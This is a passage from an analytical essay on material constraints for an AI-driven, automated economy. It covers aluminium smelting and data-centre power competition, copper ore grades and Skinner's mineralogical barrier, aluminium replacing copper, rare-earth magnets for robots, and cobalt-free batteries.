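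Massena East closed in 2014 because it could not compete with cheaper producers abroad, and Hawesville stopped before the current AI boom, so data centres did not drive either smelter out of business. The new buyers mainly make it unlikely that smelting will resume at the old sites and harder for new smelters to find power. S&P Global reported in January 2026 that Century had been looking for an electricity deal for two years, and that a smelter planned by Emirates Global Aluminium in Oklahoma still depended on one.

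SAFE has an interest in making the industry's situation look serious, but most of its figures agree with official ones. Seo says the United States imports 84% of the primary aluminium (metal made from ore) that it uses, while Merrill puts reliance on imports at 60%. Both can be right, because Merrill counts metal recovered from discarded products as domestic supply. Seo counts five operating smelters, but one of them seems to be idle, since Merrill's account leaves only four running in 2025. The claim in SAFE's fact sheet that a single smelter uses about 11 terawatt-hours a year is misleading. That figure would fit only a very large new plant, since at 15 MWh a tonne all American smelters together used about 10 terawatt-hours in 2025.

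The $40 and $115 thresholds are SAFE's own estimates and deserve more caution. The $81 average also includes many small factories, and a smelter that takes a large, steady load can usually negotiate a lower price. Even so, the gap between $40 and $115 is so wide that sizeable errors would not change the ranking of the two buyers.

Some governments pay to keep smelters open. In September 2026 Bell Bay in Tasmania, one of Australia's four big smelters, secured a five-year power deal and a $200 million bailout from the state and federal governments (Wilson, 2026, *Aluminium smelter secures five-year power deal and $200 million state-federal bailout*). The Mozal smelter in Mozambique, however, stopped production in 2026 after failing to secure affordable power. It was still closed in July, according to de Bruyn (2026, *South32 to sell most of its aluminium assets to Alcoa Corporation*).

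Aluminium companies usually respond to expensive electricity by moving production to places where power is cheap. Iceland made about 750,000 tonnes of aluminium in 2025, more than the United States, and Canada made 3.3 million, largely with hydropower. Moving production works as long as there are places where few other buyers want the power, but it also exposes supply to local shocks, such as the attacks on Gulf smelters in 2026. World output in the first nine months of that year was 1.0% lower than a year earlier, according to *Primäraluminium* (Szombathy, 2026).

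### Scrap in place of electricity

The best substitute for smelting is recycling scrap, because a recycler only has to melt the metal and adjust the mix. Heating aluminium from room temperature to a liquid at 960°C takes at least 0.39 MWh a tonne, compared with 5.99 MWh for making it from alumina. In practice, recycling takes about 5% of the energy of primary production, according to the World Economic Forum. Most recyclers burn gas in their furnaces, so they hardly compete with data centres for electricity.

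Recycled metal made up 36% of world aluminium production, according to the World Economic Forum's *Aluminium industry net zero tracker 2024* (2024). The American share is over 80%, but that figure overstates how much recycling adds to supply. By Merrill's count, 56% of the 3.6 million tonnes that American recyclers recovered from scrap in 2025 came from factory offcuts, which add nothing to the total supply when remelted. Discarded products yielded the other 1.6 million tonnes, about 28% of consumption.

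The United States could recycle more aluminium. It exported 2.2 million tonnes of scrap in 2025 and imported 0.9 million, so its net exports were about twice its primary aluminium output. SAFE wants the government to treat scrap as a strategic asset. Employment has already shifted towards recycling. The Aluminum Association's *New Jobs Report Shows Strength, Resiliency of U.S. Aluminum Industry* (2026) reports over 20% more recycling jobs than in 2024.

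Automation could help more in recycling than it does in smelting. Scrap arrives as a mixture of alloys, and elements such as iron and silicon are hard to remove once the alloys have melted together. Much mixed scrap therefore ends up in castings such as engine blocks, which tolerate impurities. Robots that took apart old cars and sorted the pieces by alloy could make more of the scrap fit for sheet metal. Their cheap labour would indirectly save electricity, because the recycled metal would replace some newly smelted aluminium.

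Buyers can also replace aluminium with other materials. Merrill lists steel, glass and plastics as alternatives in packaging, and composites, magnesium and titanium in vehicles. Copper can replace it in wiring, although the pressure is mostly to replace copper with aluminium. High American aluminium prices have already led some carmakers to switch to steel. These alternatives make σ higher for the economy as a whole than for a smelter, though they also take energy to make.

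The supply of scrap depends on how much aluminium people bought years ago. If demand grows at a rate g per year, products last T years and recyclers recover a share r of the old metal, scrap can meet this share of current demand:

s = r / (1 + g)^T

Using a single T for all aluminium is a simplification, because cans come back as scrap within months and window frames after decades. With a T of 20 years and 80% recovery, scrap could meet 80% of demand in an economy that had stopped growing, and 44% in one growing at 3% a year. World aluminium production has recently grown at close to that rate, more than doubling between 2000 and 2024, according to *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025* (Hasanbeigi and Springer, 2025). If robots expanded the economy by 30% a year and demand for aluminium kept up, scrap could meet only 0.4% of demand, and smelters would have to make nearly all the metal.

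## Copper, falling ore grades and replacement by aluminium

Copper is fairly easy to separate from its ore, but the ore contains very little of it. Aluminium ore is rich and plentiful, though difficult to split with electricity. The average copper ore grade, meaning the percentage of copper in the mined rock, has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an essay on how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Mining companies can respond by processing more rock, and their customers by switching to other metals, mainly aluminium.

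### Why poorer ore costs more

Most copper ore is ordinary rock with small grains of copper sulphide scattered through it. Mines blast the ore loose and haul it to a mill, which grinds it to powder, mixes it with water and blows air through the mixture. The sulphide grains stick to the bubbles and float to the top, forming a concentrate of 20% to 30% copper. Smelters and refineries then turn the concentrate into pure metal.

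The concentrate is much the same whatever ore it came from, so the grade affects only the cost of mining and milling. Halving the grade doubles the rock a mine must move and grind for each tonne of metal. If a mill recovers 85% of the copper, a tonne of metal takes about 59 tonnes of ore at a grade of 2% and 235 tonnes at 0.5%. A typical open pit must also move 2.5 tonnes of waste rock for each tonne of ore, according to an estimate used by the geologist Brian Skinner in *Earth resources* (1979).

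Skinner's energy figures, converted to gigajoules (GJ) per tonne of copper, fit a simple formula in which g is the grade in percent:

E = 54/g + 47

The first term covers mining and milling, and the second covers smelting and refining. Halving the ore grade from 0.7% to 0.35% raises the total energy from about 124 GJ to 201 GJ, a little over 60%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites a statistical comparison of 34 metals that implies a rise of about 50% for each halving. Poorer ores also often have finer grains and need longer grinding, so halving the grade can more than double the energy used at the mine.

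Better technology has offset most of the effect of falling ore grades on energy use. *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025) uses figures from *Historical, Current, and Future Energy Demand from Global Copper Production* (Rötzer and Schmidt, 2020). A tonne of copper took about 70 GJ in 1930, when the average grade was 1.7%, and 69 GJ in 2010, when it was 0.7%. The trend since 1970 is less encouraging. Energy use had fallen to 53 GJ per tonne by then, mainly because open pits replaced underground mines and machinery and power stations improved, but it rose by 30% by 2010 as the grade nearly halved. These levels are well below Skinner's for similar grades, so the two sources probably count energy differently, and the trend is more reliable than the levels.

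The pattern was similar in Chile, the largest producer, over a shorter period. *Decreasing Ore Grades in Global Metallic Mining*, by Calvo, Mudd and colleagues, found that the average grade in Chilean copper mines fell by 28.8% in ten years, though the published article (2016) puts the fall at about 25%. Between 2003 and 2013 the mines' energy use rose by 46% and their copper output by 30%. Energy per tonne of copper therefore rose by about 12%, while the ore needed per tonne rose by a third or more. Mines must have become more efficient at handling rock, or much of their energy use does not depend on the grade.

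### How much copper is left

*Copper*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary (Flanagan, 2026), lists 980 million tonnes of copper in reserves, the deposits that companies can mine profitably today. Mines produced 23 million tonnes in 2025, so reserves would last 43 years at that rate. In 1995 they would have lasted 31 years at that year's rate. Reserves have since tripled, even though output has more than doubled, because companies prove new reserves when they need them and higher prices make poorer ore worth mining.

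Resources, which also include known or estimated deposits that are not yet profitable to mine, are a better guide to the long run. Flanagan gives 1.5 billion tonnes of copper in identified deposits and an estimated 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones. Together they would last over 200 years at the present rate of mining, about 70 years if output grew by 3% a year, and about 16 years if it grew by 30% a year.

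Some geologists think these figures are far too low, because they cover only the top kilometre of the crust for the most important type of deposit. Philibert and Arndt cite an estimate of 89 billion tonnes down to 3.3 kilometres, though they doubt that anyone will ever mine it all. Arndt et al., in *Future Global Mineral Resources*, also conclude that resources are much larger than most estimates, but Nicholas Arndt is an author of both works, so they are not independent. However, companies now find fewer deposits than they used to, despite spending much more on exploration.

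The nearer problem is how slowly new mines open. A major mine takes 15 to 20 years from discovery to production, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physical limits of AI. It projects that copper demand, including recycled metal, will grow from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, or 2.7% a year. Data centres used about 500,000 tonnes in 2024, less than 2% of the total, but they also need power lines and transformers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that data centres use three or four times as much base metal when the grid is included, according to Jardim (2026) in *Grid infrastructure requirements reshape base metals demand outlook to 2040*. If that ratio holds for copper, and the 500,000 tonnes cover only the facilities, data centres already account for 5% to 7% of copper demand.

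*Photons = Tokens* quotes the mining executive Robert Friedland, who says that to sustain economic growth of 3% a year, the world must mine as much copper in the next two decades as in the past ten thousand years. This is somewhat exaggerated, since past production comes to roughly 800 million tonnes and 20 years of mining, with output growing 3% a year, would yield about 620 million.

### Skinner's barrier

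Skinner argued that copper ore grades would not keep declining smoothly. In most rocks, copper is too dilute to form its own minerals, and its atoms instead take the place of other atoms in the crystals of common silicates such as mica. Separate grains of copper minerals form only where an unusual geological process has concentrated the metal, to at least about 0.1% in the case of copper sulphides. Grinding can free these grains, but extracting copper atoms from a silicate requires destroying the crystal chemically. Skinner called the jump from one kind of source to the other the mineralogical barrier.

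| Grade | Energy per tonne of copper, sulphide ore | Energy per tonne of copper, silicate rock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 120 GJ | 850 GJ |
| 0.1% | 580 GJ | 5,700 GJ |
| 0.01% | 5,400 GJ (no such ore exists) | 56,000 GJ |

Extracting copper from silicate rock takes seven to ten times as much energy as extracting it from sulphide ore of the same grade. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the increase at 100 to 1,000 times. The two figures are probably consistent, because silicate rock also contains much less copper than any ore. Going from sulphide ore with 0.7% copper to silicate rock with 0.01% multiplies the energy by about 460.

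The chemistry behind the barrier is sound, but the cost of crossing it is a guess. Skinner started from a process that extracts aluminium from clay containing 15.9% of the metal. He assumed that the same treatment would work on mica containing 0.3% copper, and that the cost per tonne of metal would rise in inverse proportion to the metal content. He called this a long extrapolation and, if anything, an optimistic one.

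The amount of copper at grades just above and below the barrier is also uncertain. Skinner's argument suggests that copper's distribution by grade has two separate peaks, one for ores and one for common rock, with little copper in between. Auping (2014), in *Modelling the Skinner Thesis*, reports that the best data on ore grades cannot distinguish one peak from two. In his simulations, grades declined more slowly with two peaks than with one, presumably because more of the copper then lies in the richer peak, where miners are working. This is the reverse of what people usually take the barrier to mean. Skinner himself mentioned lumps of manganese ore on the deep-sea floor, with up to 1.5% copper, as a possible source to use before common rock.

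Falling copper ore grades would matter only after the economy had grown several times over. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that doubling the stock of buildings and machines would require mining as much copper again as has ever been mined. Miners would then be working ore of about 0.37% copper. An economy five times today's size would have to use ore of 0.25% and twice as much mining equipment per tonne. At ten times today's size, the grade would be about 0.15% and the equipment needed per tonne would be 3.3 times as much. That economy would require about 7.2 billion more tonnes of copper, but the Geological Survey counts resources of only 5 billion. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that its extrapolation probably fails at that scale. An economy that large would almost certainly have to use less copper per unit of output.

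### Aluminium in place of copper

Aluminium has 61% of copper's conductivity for the same cross-section and about 30% of its density. An aluminium cable that carries the same current therefore needs 1/0.61 = 1.64 times the cross-section, which makes it 28% thicker, but it weighs only 1.64 × 0.30 = 0.49 times as much. In July 2026 copper cost about $13,000 a tonne and aluminium $3,100, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, so about $1,500 of aluminium could replace a tonne of copper.

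Buyers start to switch from copper to aluminium when copper costs about 3.5 times as much per tonne, according to an executive at the cable maker Nexans, cited by the news site 钛媒体 in *小摩：欧车企跟进“以铝代铜”浪潮，今年或冲击全球2%铜需求* (2026). If only the metal mattered, they would choose aluminium whenever copper cost more than half as much per tonne as aluminium. At the 3.5 ratio, a buyer saves about six-sevenths of the metal cost but is only just willing to change, because aluminium makes other things more expensive or less reliable.

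Aluminium conductors take up more space than copper ones that do the same job. This hardly matters for overhead power lines, where low weight is an advantage and most lines are already aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper-wound ones with the same output. The extra bulk is acceptable for a pump in a factory, but a problem in a power tool, a crowded equipment cabinet or an underground duct with no room for a thicker cable.

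Joints cause more trouble. Aluminium slowly deforms under pressure, a process called creep, so a tight connection can work loose. It also forms an oxide skin that conducts poorly, and it corrodes where it touches copper. A loose or corroded joint heats up, which makes the creep worse. American builders wired many houses with aluminium in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when copper was expensive, and faulty connections caused fires. Special alloys, welded joints and better connectors now solve much of this, but they cost money and require new production lines. A manager at the connector maker TE told 每日经济新闻 that the car industry had been working on the switch to aluminium for 20 years. He also warned that cheap versions might pass short tests and fail later on the road, but TE has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells the expensive kind.

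In July 2026 copper cost more than 4.2 times as much as aluminium, and companies were switching to aluminium. Reuters' *Factbox-Why companies are swapping copper for aluminium* (2026) links the trend to the record copper price earlier in the year. Ferrari began using aluminium high-voltage cables in a hybrid model in 2025, and BMW uses aluminium widely in its newest electric drive system. Huang (2026), in *Aluminum gains ground as high copper prices push substitution across industries*, describes the same shift in power equipment and household appliances. Buyers in those industries doubted that copper would become much cheaper, which made them more willing to redesign products than if they had expected the high price to last only six months.

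JPMorgan estimates that carmakers switching from copper to aluminium could affect about 2% of world copper demand in 2026 and 6% by 2030. The copper-to-aluminium price ratio was about 20% above the switching point, so a 2% fall in copper use implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of very roughly 0.1 in the first year, and a 6% fall implies very roughly 0.3 by 2030. The true values are probably higher, since other industries are switching too. A single σ also describes this case badly, because there is little substitution below the switching point and a good deal above it.

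*The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that aluminium effectively caps the price of copper. This seems right for most cables and many motors, but much less so for compact equipment. The cap also depends on the price of electricity, since smelting enough aluminium to replace a tonne of copper takes over 7 megawatt-hours. In October 2026, Wood Mackenzie's *Geopolitical supply shocks and AI power crunch collide across global base metals* warned of an escalating power shortage, which would tend to raise the cap.

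### From silver to copper in solar cells

In solar panels, copper is the cheaper substitute for silver. Most solar cells collect their current through thin lines of silver paste. A 600-watt panel contains perhaps six grams of silver, which was worth about $6 in early 2025 and about $14 at the end of that year. Chinese factories were selling such panels for about $60, so silver became one of the panels' largest material costs.

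Copper conducts almost as well as silver and costs less than a hundredth as much by weight. But it oxidises in the furnaces that harden the paste on solar cells, and copper atoms that drift into the silicon spoil the cell. Manufacturers can instead plate copper on at low temperature, or coat copper particles with a little silver. The Chinese company Aiko was already selling cells without silver when its larger rival LONGi said in January 2026 that it would begin mass production with copper that year. The change took a few years of high silver prices and relied on existing technology. It will slightly increase demand for copper.

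### What prices have done

If poorer ore were making metals scarcer, their prices should have risen faster than other prices. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that they would not. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a growing population to run short of resources, accepted with two colleagues. Ehrlich's side chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and imagined buying $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more after ten years, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

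World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet all the metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket lost more than half its value, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Critics reply that Simon was lucky with the dates. The bet began near the end of a commodity boom, and a deep recession followed. Tin fell partly because an international cartel that had been propping up its price collapsed in 1985. Economists who later reran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won about 60% of them. Those periods overlap, so they provide far fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that Simon's win revealed a steady law. Ten years is probably too short to test for depletion, because recessions and waves of investment move metal prices much more than geology does in that time.

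Copper prices over a longer period give some support to both men. Copper sold for about 16 cents a pound in 1900, which is very roughly $14,000 a tonne in today's money. By the 1990s it cost around $2,000 a tonne, or about $4,000 in today's money, even though ore grades had fallen by more than half. Philibert and Arndt calculate that the real price then roughly doubled by 2025, and it has risen further since. In July 2026 it was close to its 1900 level, though the ore was only a quarter as rich. Better technology more than offset falling grades for most of the 20th century but has not done so since. China's industrial growth probably explains more of the recent rise than poorer ore does, since the energy needed per tonne has not doubled.

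These comparisons use consumer prices, which consist largely of wages. If automation made most goods much cheaper, copper could become more expensive relative to them even if mining costs fell.

### How far automation could offset poorer ore

According to Flanagan, American copper mines and plants employed 13,000 people in 2025 and produced about 1 million tonnes of copper worth $11 billion. Assuming each worker cost $120,000 a year including benefits, direct labour came to about 14% of revenue. Without that cost, mines could produce a tonne of copper from 0.43% ore for what it now costs from 0.5% ore, even if every other cost rose in proportion to the amount of rock processed. If grades fell as fast as Chile's did after 2003, they would cancel that gain in four or five years.

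Automation would save more by making trucks, mills, explosives and power cheaper. If it halved the full cost of moving and grinding a tonne of rock, copper from 0.25% ore would cost no more than copper from 0.5% ore does today. Such a halving seems plausible and would offset the fall in grade that *The AI Industrial Explosion* predicts for an economy five times the present size. Fortescue, an Australian mining company, is already buying 360 driverless battery-electric trucks.

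Better methods could add to this. Crushing and grinding take about 37% of a mine's energy. Philibert and Arndt describe an experimental technique that bursts rock from within using electric pulses and might cut the electricity needed for crushing and grinding by up to 80%. If it worked at full scale, it would lower a mine's energy use by up to about 30%. Philibert and Arndt also cite an estimate that mining is about one-third energy-efficient on average. Eliminating all the wasted energy would therefore offset a fall in grade to about 0.17%, just below the practical floor of 0.2% for ordinary milling. No mine will eliminate all of it, so energy savings alone will not be enough for miners to reach Skinner's barrier.

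Water also limits copper mining in the Chilean desert, but mines can largely overcome this by using energy to desalt seawater and pump it uphill. Producing a tonne of copper takes 50 to 100 cubic metres of water. Desalting 100 cubic metres uses about 0.3 megawatt-hours, and pumping it up to a mine at 3,000 metres uses at least another 0.8. Chilean mines already buy desalted seawater on a large scale.

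Robots might help most underground. Deep mines need expensive ventilation and cooling, and rock falls endanger the crew. The owner of Kidd Creek in Canada, which is almost 3 kilometres deep, shelved a plan to go deeper because of the cost and the technical difficulty. Machines tolerate heat and bad air better than people, although they also break down in collapsing tunnels. Mining companies would first have to find the deep deposits, and surveys from the surface lose detail with depth. Cheap automated drilling would help locate them, but it would do less to reduce local opposition, which often delays new mines.

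## Replacing rare earths in magnets and cobalt in batteries

Robots in a copper mine would run on electric motors. Most compact, powerful motors contain magnets made with rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals. Manufacturers need only small amounts of these metals, but China refines over 90% of them and restricted exports in 2010 and again since 2025. Battery makers had a similar worry about cobalt and largely resolved it by changing the battery chemistry.

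### What neodymium and dysprosium do

The strongest permanent magnets on the market are made of an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron, with about 30% rare earths by weight. Iron provides most of the magnetism, but on its own it loses its magnetisation easily. Some of neodymium's electrons form a lopsided cloud that fits into the crystal best in one orientation. This ties the magnetism of the surrounding iron atoms to one axis of the crystal, so only a strong opposing field can reverse it.

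Heat weakens neodymium's hold on the direction of the magnetism. A motor under heavy load can reach 150°C, where the field from its own coils could permanently weaken an ordinary neodymium magnet. Dysprosium holds the direction more firmly, so manufacturers replace some of the neodymium with it, typically a few percent of the magnet's weight. The magnetism of dysprosium atoms opposes that of the iron, so they make the magnet slightly weaker when cold.

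Ferrite, the dark ceramic in fridge magnets, consists of iron oxide with strontium or barium and contains no rare earths. Its weakness is a low energy product, which measures how much magnetic energy a given volume of magnet can supply to the space around it. Good neodymium magnets reach about 400 kilojoules per cubic metre and good ferrites about 40. In an ideal motor with no stray field, the volume of magnet needed is

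V = B²G / (μ₀E)

B is the field in the gap between the motor's fixed and moving parts, G is the volume of the gap, E is the energy product and μ₀ is a physical constant. A field of 0.7 tesla in a gap of 100 cubic centimetres takes about 0.7 kg of neodymium magnet or 4.8 kg of ferrite.

The effect is smaller than this in real motors, because magnets are a small part of their weight and engineers can reshape the iron parts to produce more of the torque. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that ferrite would make an electric car's motor about 30% heavier. Engineers could instead keep the motor the same size and accept a weaker field, but with half the field, the coils need twice the current for the same torque and give off four times the heat.

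The magnet supplier Radial Magnets says ferrite is available at unlimited scale and is about ten times cheaper per unit of magnetic energy than rare-earth magnets, though cold can demagnetise it. Ferrite motors are also heavier, which hardly matters in a pump bolted to a floor but adds up in a robot's arm, where the shoulder has to lift the motor in the elbow.

### Magnets for the robots themselves

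A humanoid robot contains 3.5 to 4 kg of rare-earth magnets, according to industry estimates cited by the price-reporting agency Argus Media. The drive motor of an electric car typically contains 1 to 2 kg. Humanoids need more because they may have 30 to 40 motorised joints. Powered tools could raise the figure further, according to Adamas Intelligence's *What Boston Dynamics Atlas reveals about the future of NdFeB magnet demand*.

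Robots are still a tiny part of the magnet market. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* put humanoids' use at under 35 tonnes a year, compared with a forecast of over 60,000 tonnes for electric cars in 2025. Some market participants expected 890,000 humanoids a year by 2030, which would take about 3,200 tonnes, or roughly a twentieth of the electric car forecast. Supply could probably keep up with that.

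Musk has projected 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040. *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets*, by Adamas Intelligence, calculates that they would take 186 times the current annual output of neodymium magnets. At 4 kg of magnets per robot, they would contain about 12 million tonnes of rare earths, mostly neodymium and praseodymium. Known reserves of all rare earths are roughly 90 million tonnes of oxide, and these two metals make up about a fifth of production. The robots would therefore need very roughly three-quarters of the neodymium and praseodymium in today's reserves. Companies would find more, as they have with copper, but they would also have to build mines and refineries at an extraordinary pace.

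Magnets would add little to the price of a robot. Even at $100 a kilogram, 4 kg would cost $400, while Unitree's small G1 humanoid sells for about $13,500, according to *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026). A robot maker could pay several times the normal price for magnets and still make money, but it could not build the same design without them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists steel, aluminium, copper, plastics and electronics as the materials of a robot's body and does not mention magnets.

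### Why nobody can mine dysprosium alone

Rare earths occur together and are hard to separate because they are chemically similar. *Rare Earths and the Balance Problem* (Binnemans, Jones and colleagues, 2018) gives estimated world production for 2010–2014.

| Element | Tonnes of oxide per year | Tonnes per tonne of dysprosium |
|---|---|---|
| Cerium | 51,430 | 38 |
| Lanthanum | 35,146 | 26 |
| Neodymium | 22,391 | 16.5 |
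| Dysprosium | 1,357 | 1 |
| Terbium | 407 | 0.3 |
| All rare earths | 137,724 | 101 |

The proportions of rare earths are fixed within a deposit but differ between deposits. Clays in southern China are relatively rich in dysprosium, while the ores that supply most neodymium contain little of it. A company that wants more dysprosium from an average mix of ores has to process about 100 tonnes of oxides for each extra tonne. If processing costs $10 per kilogram of oxides and nobody buys the other metals, the extra dysprosium has to sell for about $1,000 a kilogram to cover the cost. It can be far cheaper if the company can sell the other metals too.

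The price of dysprosium therefore depends partly on demand for cerium, which mines produce in excess. Binnemans and colleagues report a 2011 forecast that by 2015 the world would be short of 500 tonnes of dysprosium and have a surplus of over 21,000 tonnes of cerium. New uses for cerium, such as in aluminium alloys, would help pay for dysprosium production. A boom in robots would also help somewhat, because new neodymium mines would yield some dysprosium.

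Researchers at Ames Laboratory in the United States found a more direct use for the surplus. *Ames Laboratory scientists create cheaper magnetic material* reports that they replaced dysprosium in a magnet with cerium, but had to add cobalt to keep it magnetic at high temperatures. Cobalt is mostly a by-product of copper and nickel mining. Such joint production is common, and *Life Cycle Assessment of Metals* concludes that it is difficult to treat each metal as an independent product.

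### The restrictions of 2010

In July 2010 China cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. In September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats, Japan detained the captain, and shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped. By 2011 prices had risen about tenfold for terbium and europium and 45-fold for cerium, according to Alfaro and colleagues. Cerium is the most plentiful rare earth. Its price probably rose most because the quota was set in tonnes and exporters filled it with more valuable metals.

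In *Novel Indicators for the Quantification of Resilience in Critical Material Supply Chains*, Sprecher, Daigo and colleagues (2017) used a record of 220 events and interviews with 16 experts to reconstruct how users of neodymium magnets responded to the shortage. Many buyers at first made it worse. The Japanese trader Santoku already held a year's worth of recyclable waste, but its customers demanded two years' supply, so it bought the rest at the highest prices. German companies had only about five weeks of magnets in stock, and some European manufacturers accepted temporary stoppages.

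Switching to a weaker grade of magnet took almost no time, and about 20% of one large supplier's customers did so. Another 10% switched to samarium–cobalt magnets, which contain a different rare earth. About two years after the crisis, several makers of audio equipment and factory machinery had almost entirely replaced neodymium magnets with rare-earth-free ones. Magnet makers cut dysprosium content by up to half within three years by learning to place it only along the boundaries of the crystal grains, where it is most effective. They moved that quickly because they had already done the basic research and shelved the method as too expensive.

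Mining responded more slowly. Output outside China rose from 3,500 tonnes before the crisis to 16,000 in 2014, and much of the early increase came from mines that were already working. Opening a new mine took 4 to 13 years. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened, but its owner went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. Companies announced at least seven recycling plants, but these produced a negligible amount of magnet material.

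Sprecher and colleagues estimate that substitution reduced demand for neodymium magnets by about 10% a year, while new mining added at most 4% of the market a year. If the price rose tenfold and buyers used 10% less within a year, the elasticity of substitution (σ) was about 0.05. This figure is rough because the estimates are good only to an order of magnitude, but it suggests that buyers could substitute very little at first.

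Alfaro and colleagues estimate a much higher σ of 0.77 between rare earths and labour in transport equipment, or 0.59 with a method that corrects for a likely bias. They infer it from how patents responded to prices between 2002 and 2018. Their estimate also covers people who buy a petrol car instead of an electric one, so it applies to a whole industry over many years, whereas the 0.05 applies to magnet users in a crisis.

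Their patent data show a surge of inventions outside China that used rare earths more efficiently or avoided them. Exports from industries that relied heavily on rare earths then grew faster than other exports. In their model, the restrictions cost other countries between 0.013% and 0.029% of GDP, about a third of what they would have cost without the inventions. The small loss is plausible because rare earths make up a tiny share of costs. But the model compares economies before and after they adjust, and leaves out assembly lines that stand idle because they lack magnets.

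How long the crisis lasted depends on the measure. Sprecher and colleagues say recovery took two years, but Alfaro and colleagues say prices stayed high for about five. China removed its quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Prices came down because supply grew, which Alfaro and colleagues attribute mainly to China relaxing the controls and only secondarily to foreign mines.

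### Licences since 2025

In April 2025, after new American tariffs, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and of magnets containing them. The website Human Progress, which favours free markets, cited the events of 2010 to argue that markets would quickly weaken China's leverage.

China was slow to grant export licences, and its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan. The European price of dysprosium roughly tripled within a month, to about $850 a kilogram, and terbium reached about $3,000. Prices inside China changed much less. Exports recovered during the summer because officials approved more licences, and no substitute could have been ready in that time.

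China announced broader rare earth controls in October 2025, then suspended them for a year after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). China still requires the licences it introduced in April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

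The price rises were smaller than in 2010–11, but the shortage reached car factories within weeks, and magnet makers had already made the easiest savings in dysprosium. Some alternatives were further along, however. BMW and Renault were already selling electric cars whose motors use copper coils instead of magnets, and the Australian company Lynas produced its first separated dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025. In July the US Department of Defense guaranteed Mountain Pass's new owner at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, which protects the mine against the kind of price fall that bankrupted its previous owner.

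### Batteries without cobalt

In a lithium-ion battery, lithium ions move back and forth between two electrodes. In the older type, the positive electrode is lithium cobalt oxide, which is about 60% cobalt by weight. Manufacturers first replaced much of the cobalt with nickel and manganese, but kept some because it helps keep the crystal's layers in order. Lithium iron phosphate has a different crystal structure, held together by phosphate, in which iron gains and loses electrons, so it needs no cobalt or nickel.

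Iron phosphate cells have a lower voltage and store perhaps 170 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with about 260 for good nickel-based cells. The cells of a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery therefore weigh about 350 kg rather than 230. Car makers recovered part of the difference by packing cells directly into the battery case without separate modules. Iron phosphate cells are cheaper, last longer and catch fire less easily. Researchers identified the material in the mid-1990s, and by 2024 cells using it made up nearly half of the world's electric-car battery capacity.

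The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, halted exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. The price of cobalt more than doubled that year, but makers of iron phosphate cells did not need any. Many phones still use lithium cobalt oxide cells because they store more energy in a small space.

Iron phosphate cells contain no cobalt, but they still need lithium, and nearly all iron phosphate electrode material comes from China. The controls that China announced in October 2025 and then suspended included some lithium-battery materials.

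### From the element to the service

A buyer who cannot get dysprosium can look for another element, component or machine design, or for another way to do the job.

| What changes | Magnets | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Element | cerium and cobalt for dysprosium | nickel for some of the cobalt |
| Component | ferrite magnet for neodymium magnet | iron phosphate cell for cobalt cell |
| Design | motor with coils in place of magnets | car built around a heavier battery |
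| Service | fixed machine in place of a humanoid | tram in place of an electric car |

Each step down the table gives the buyer more options, so σ is usually higher for the service than for the element. After 2010, less wasteful manufacturing, weaker magnet grades and machines with different motors were more important responses than replacing an element inside an existing magnet. Buyers can also choose machines that are not humanoid. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that a self-driving vehicle is a better way to automate deliveries than a humanoid driver, and a vehicle needs far fewer motors.

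But larger changes usually take longer. According to Sprecher and colleagues, makers of consumer goods can replace a component within months if the change requires no new research. Car makers need about a year because of strict regulation, and aerospace companies need up to five years. Redesign can also shift demand to another metal. For example, motors with coils in place of magnets use more copper.

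### A survey of 62 metals

Neodymium magnets are themselves a substitute. In the late 1970s, conflict in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) cut the supply of cobalt, which the best magnets then contained, and General Motors and others developed magnets without it. *On the materials basis of modern society*, by Graedel, Harper and colleagues, investigated whether such successful substitutions are typical.

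For each of 62 metals and metalloids, they identified the main uses in 2008, covering at least 80% of consumption by weight. They drew on published research and interviews with materials scientists and product designers to choose the best substitute for each use, and rated its performance as exemplary (12.5), good (37.5), adequate (62.5) or poor (87.5). Half of all tungsten, for example, goes into hard cutting tools, where boron nitride is an adequate substitute. Another 32% goes into electrodes, steels and turbine parts, where good substitutes exist. Weighting these ratings by use, and leaving out miscellaneous uses, gives tungsten a score of about 53.

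None of the 62 metals had exemplary substitutes for all its main uses. For a dozen, substitutes for the main uses were inadequate or did not seem to exist. Dysprosium, europium, rhenium and rhodium scored badly, while aluminium and zinc did better. Graedel and colleagues concluded that in many cases substitution no longer depended on price, because even the highest price would not produce a substitute that worked as well.

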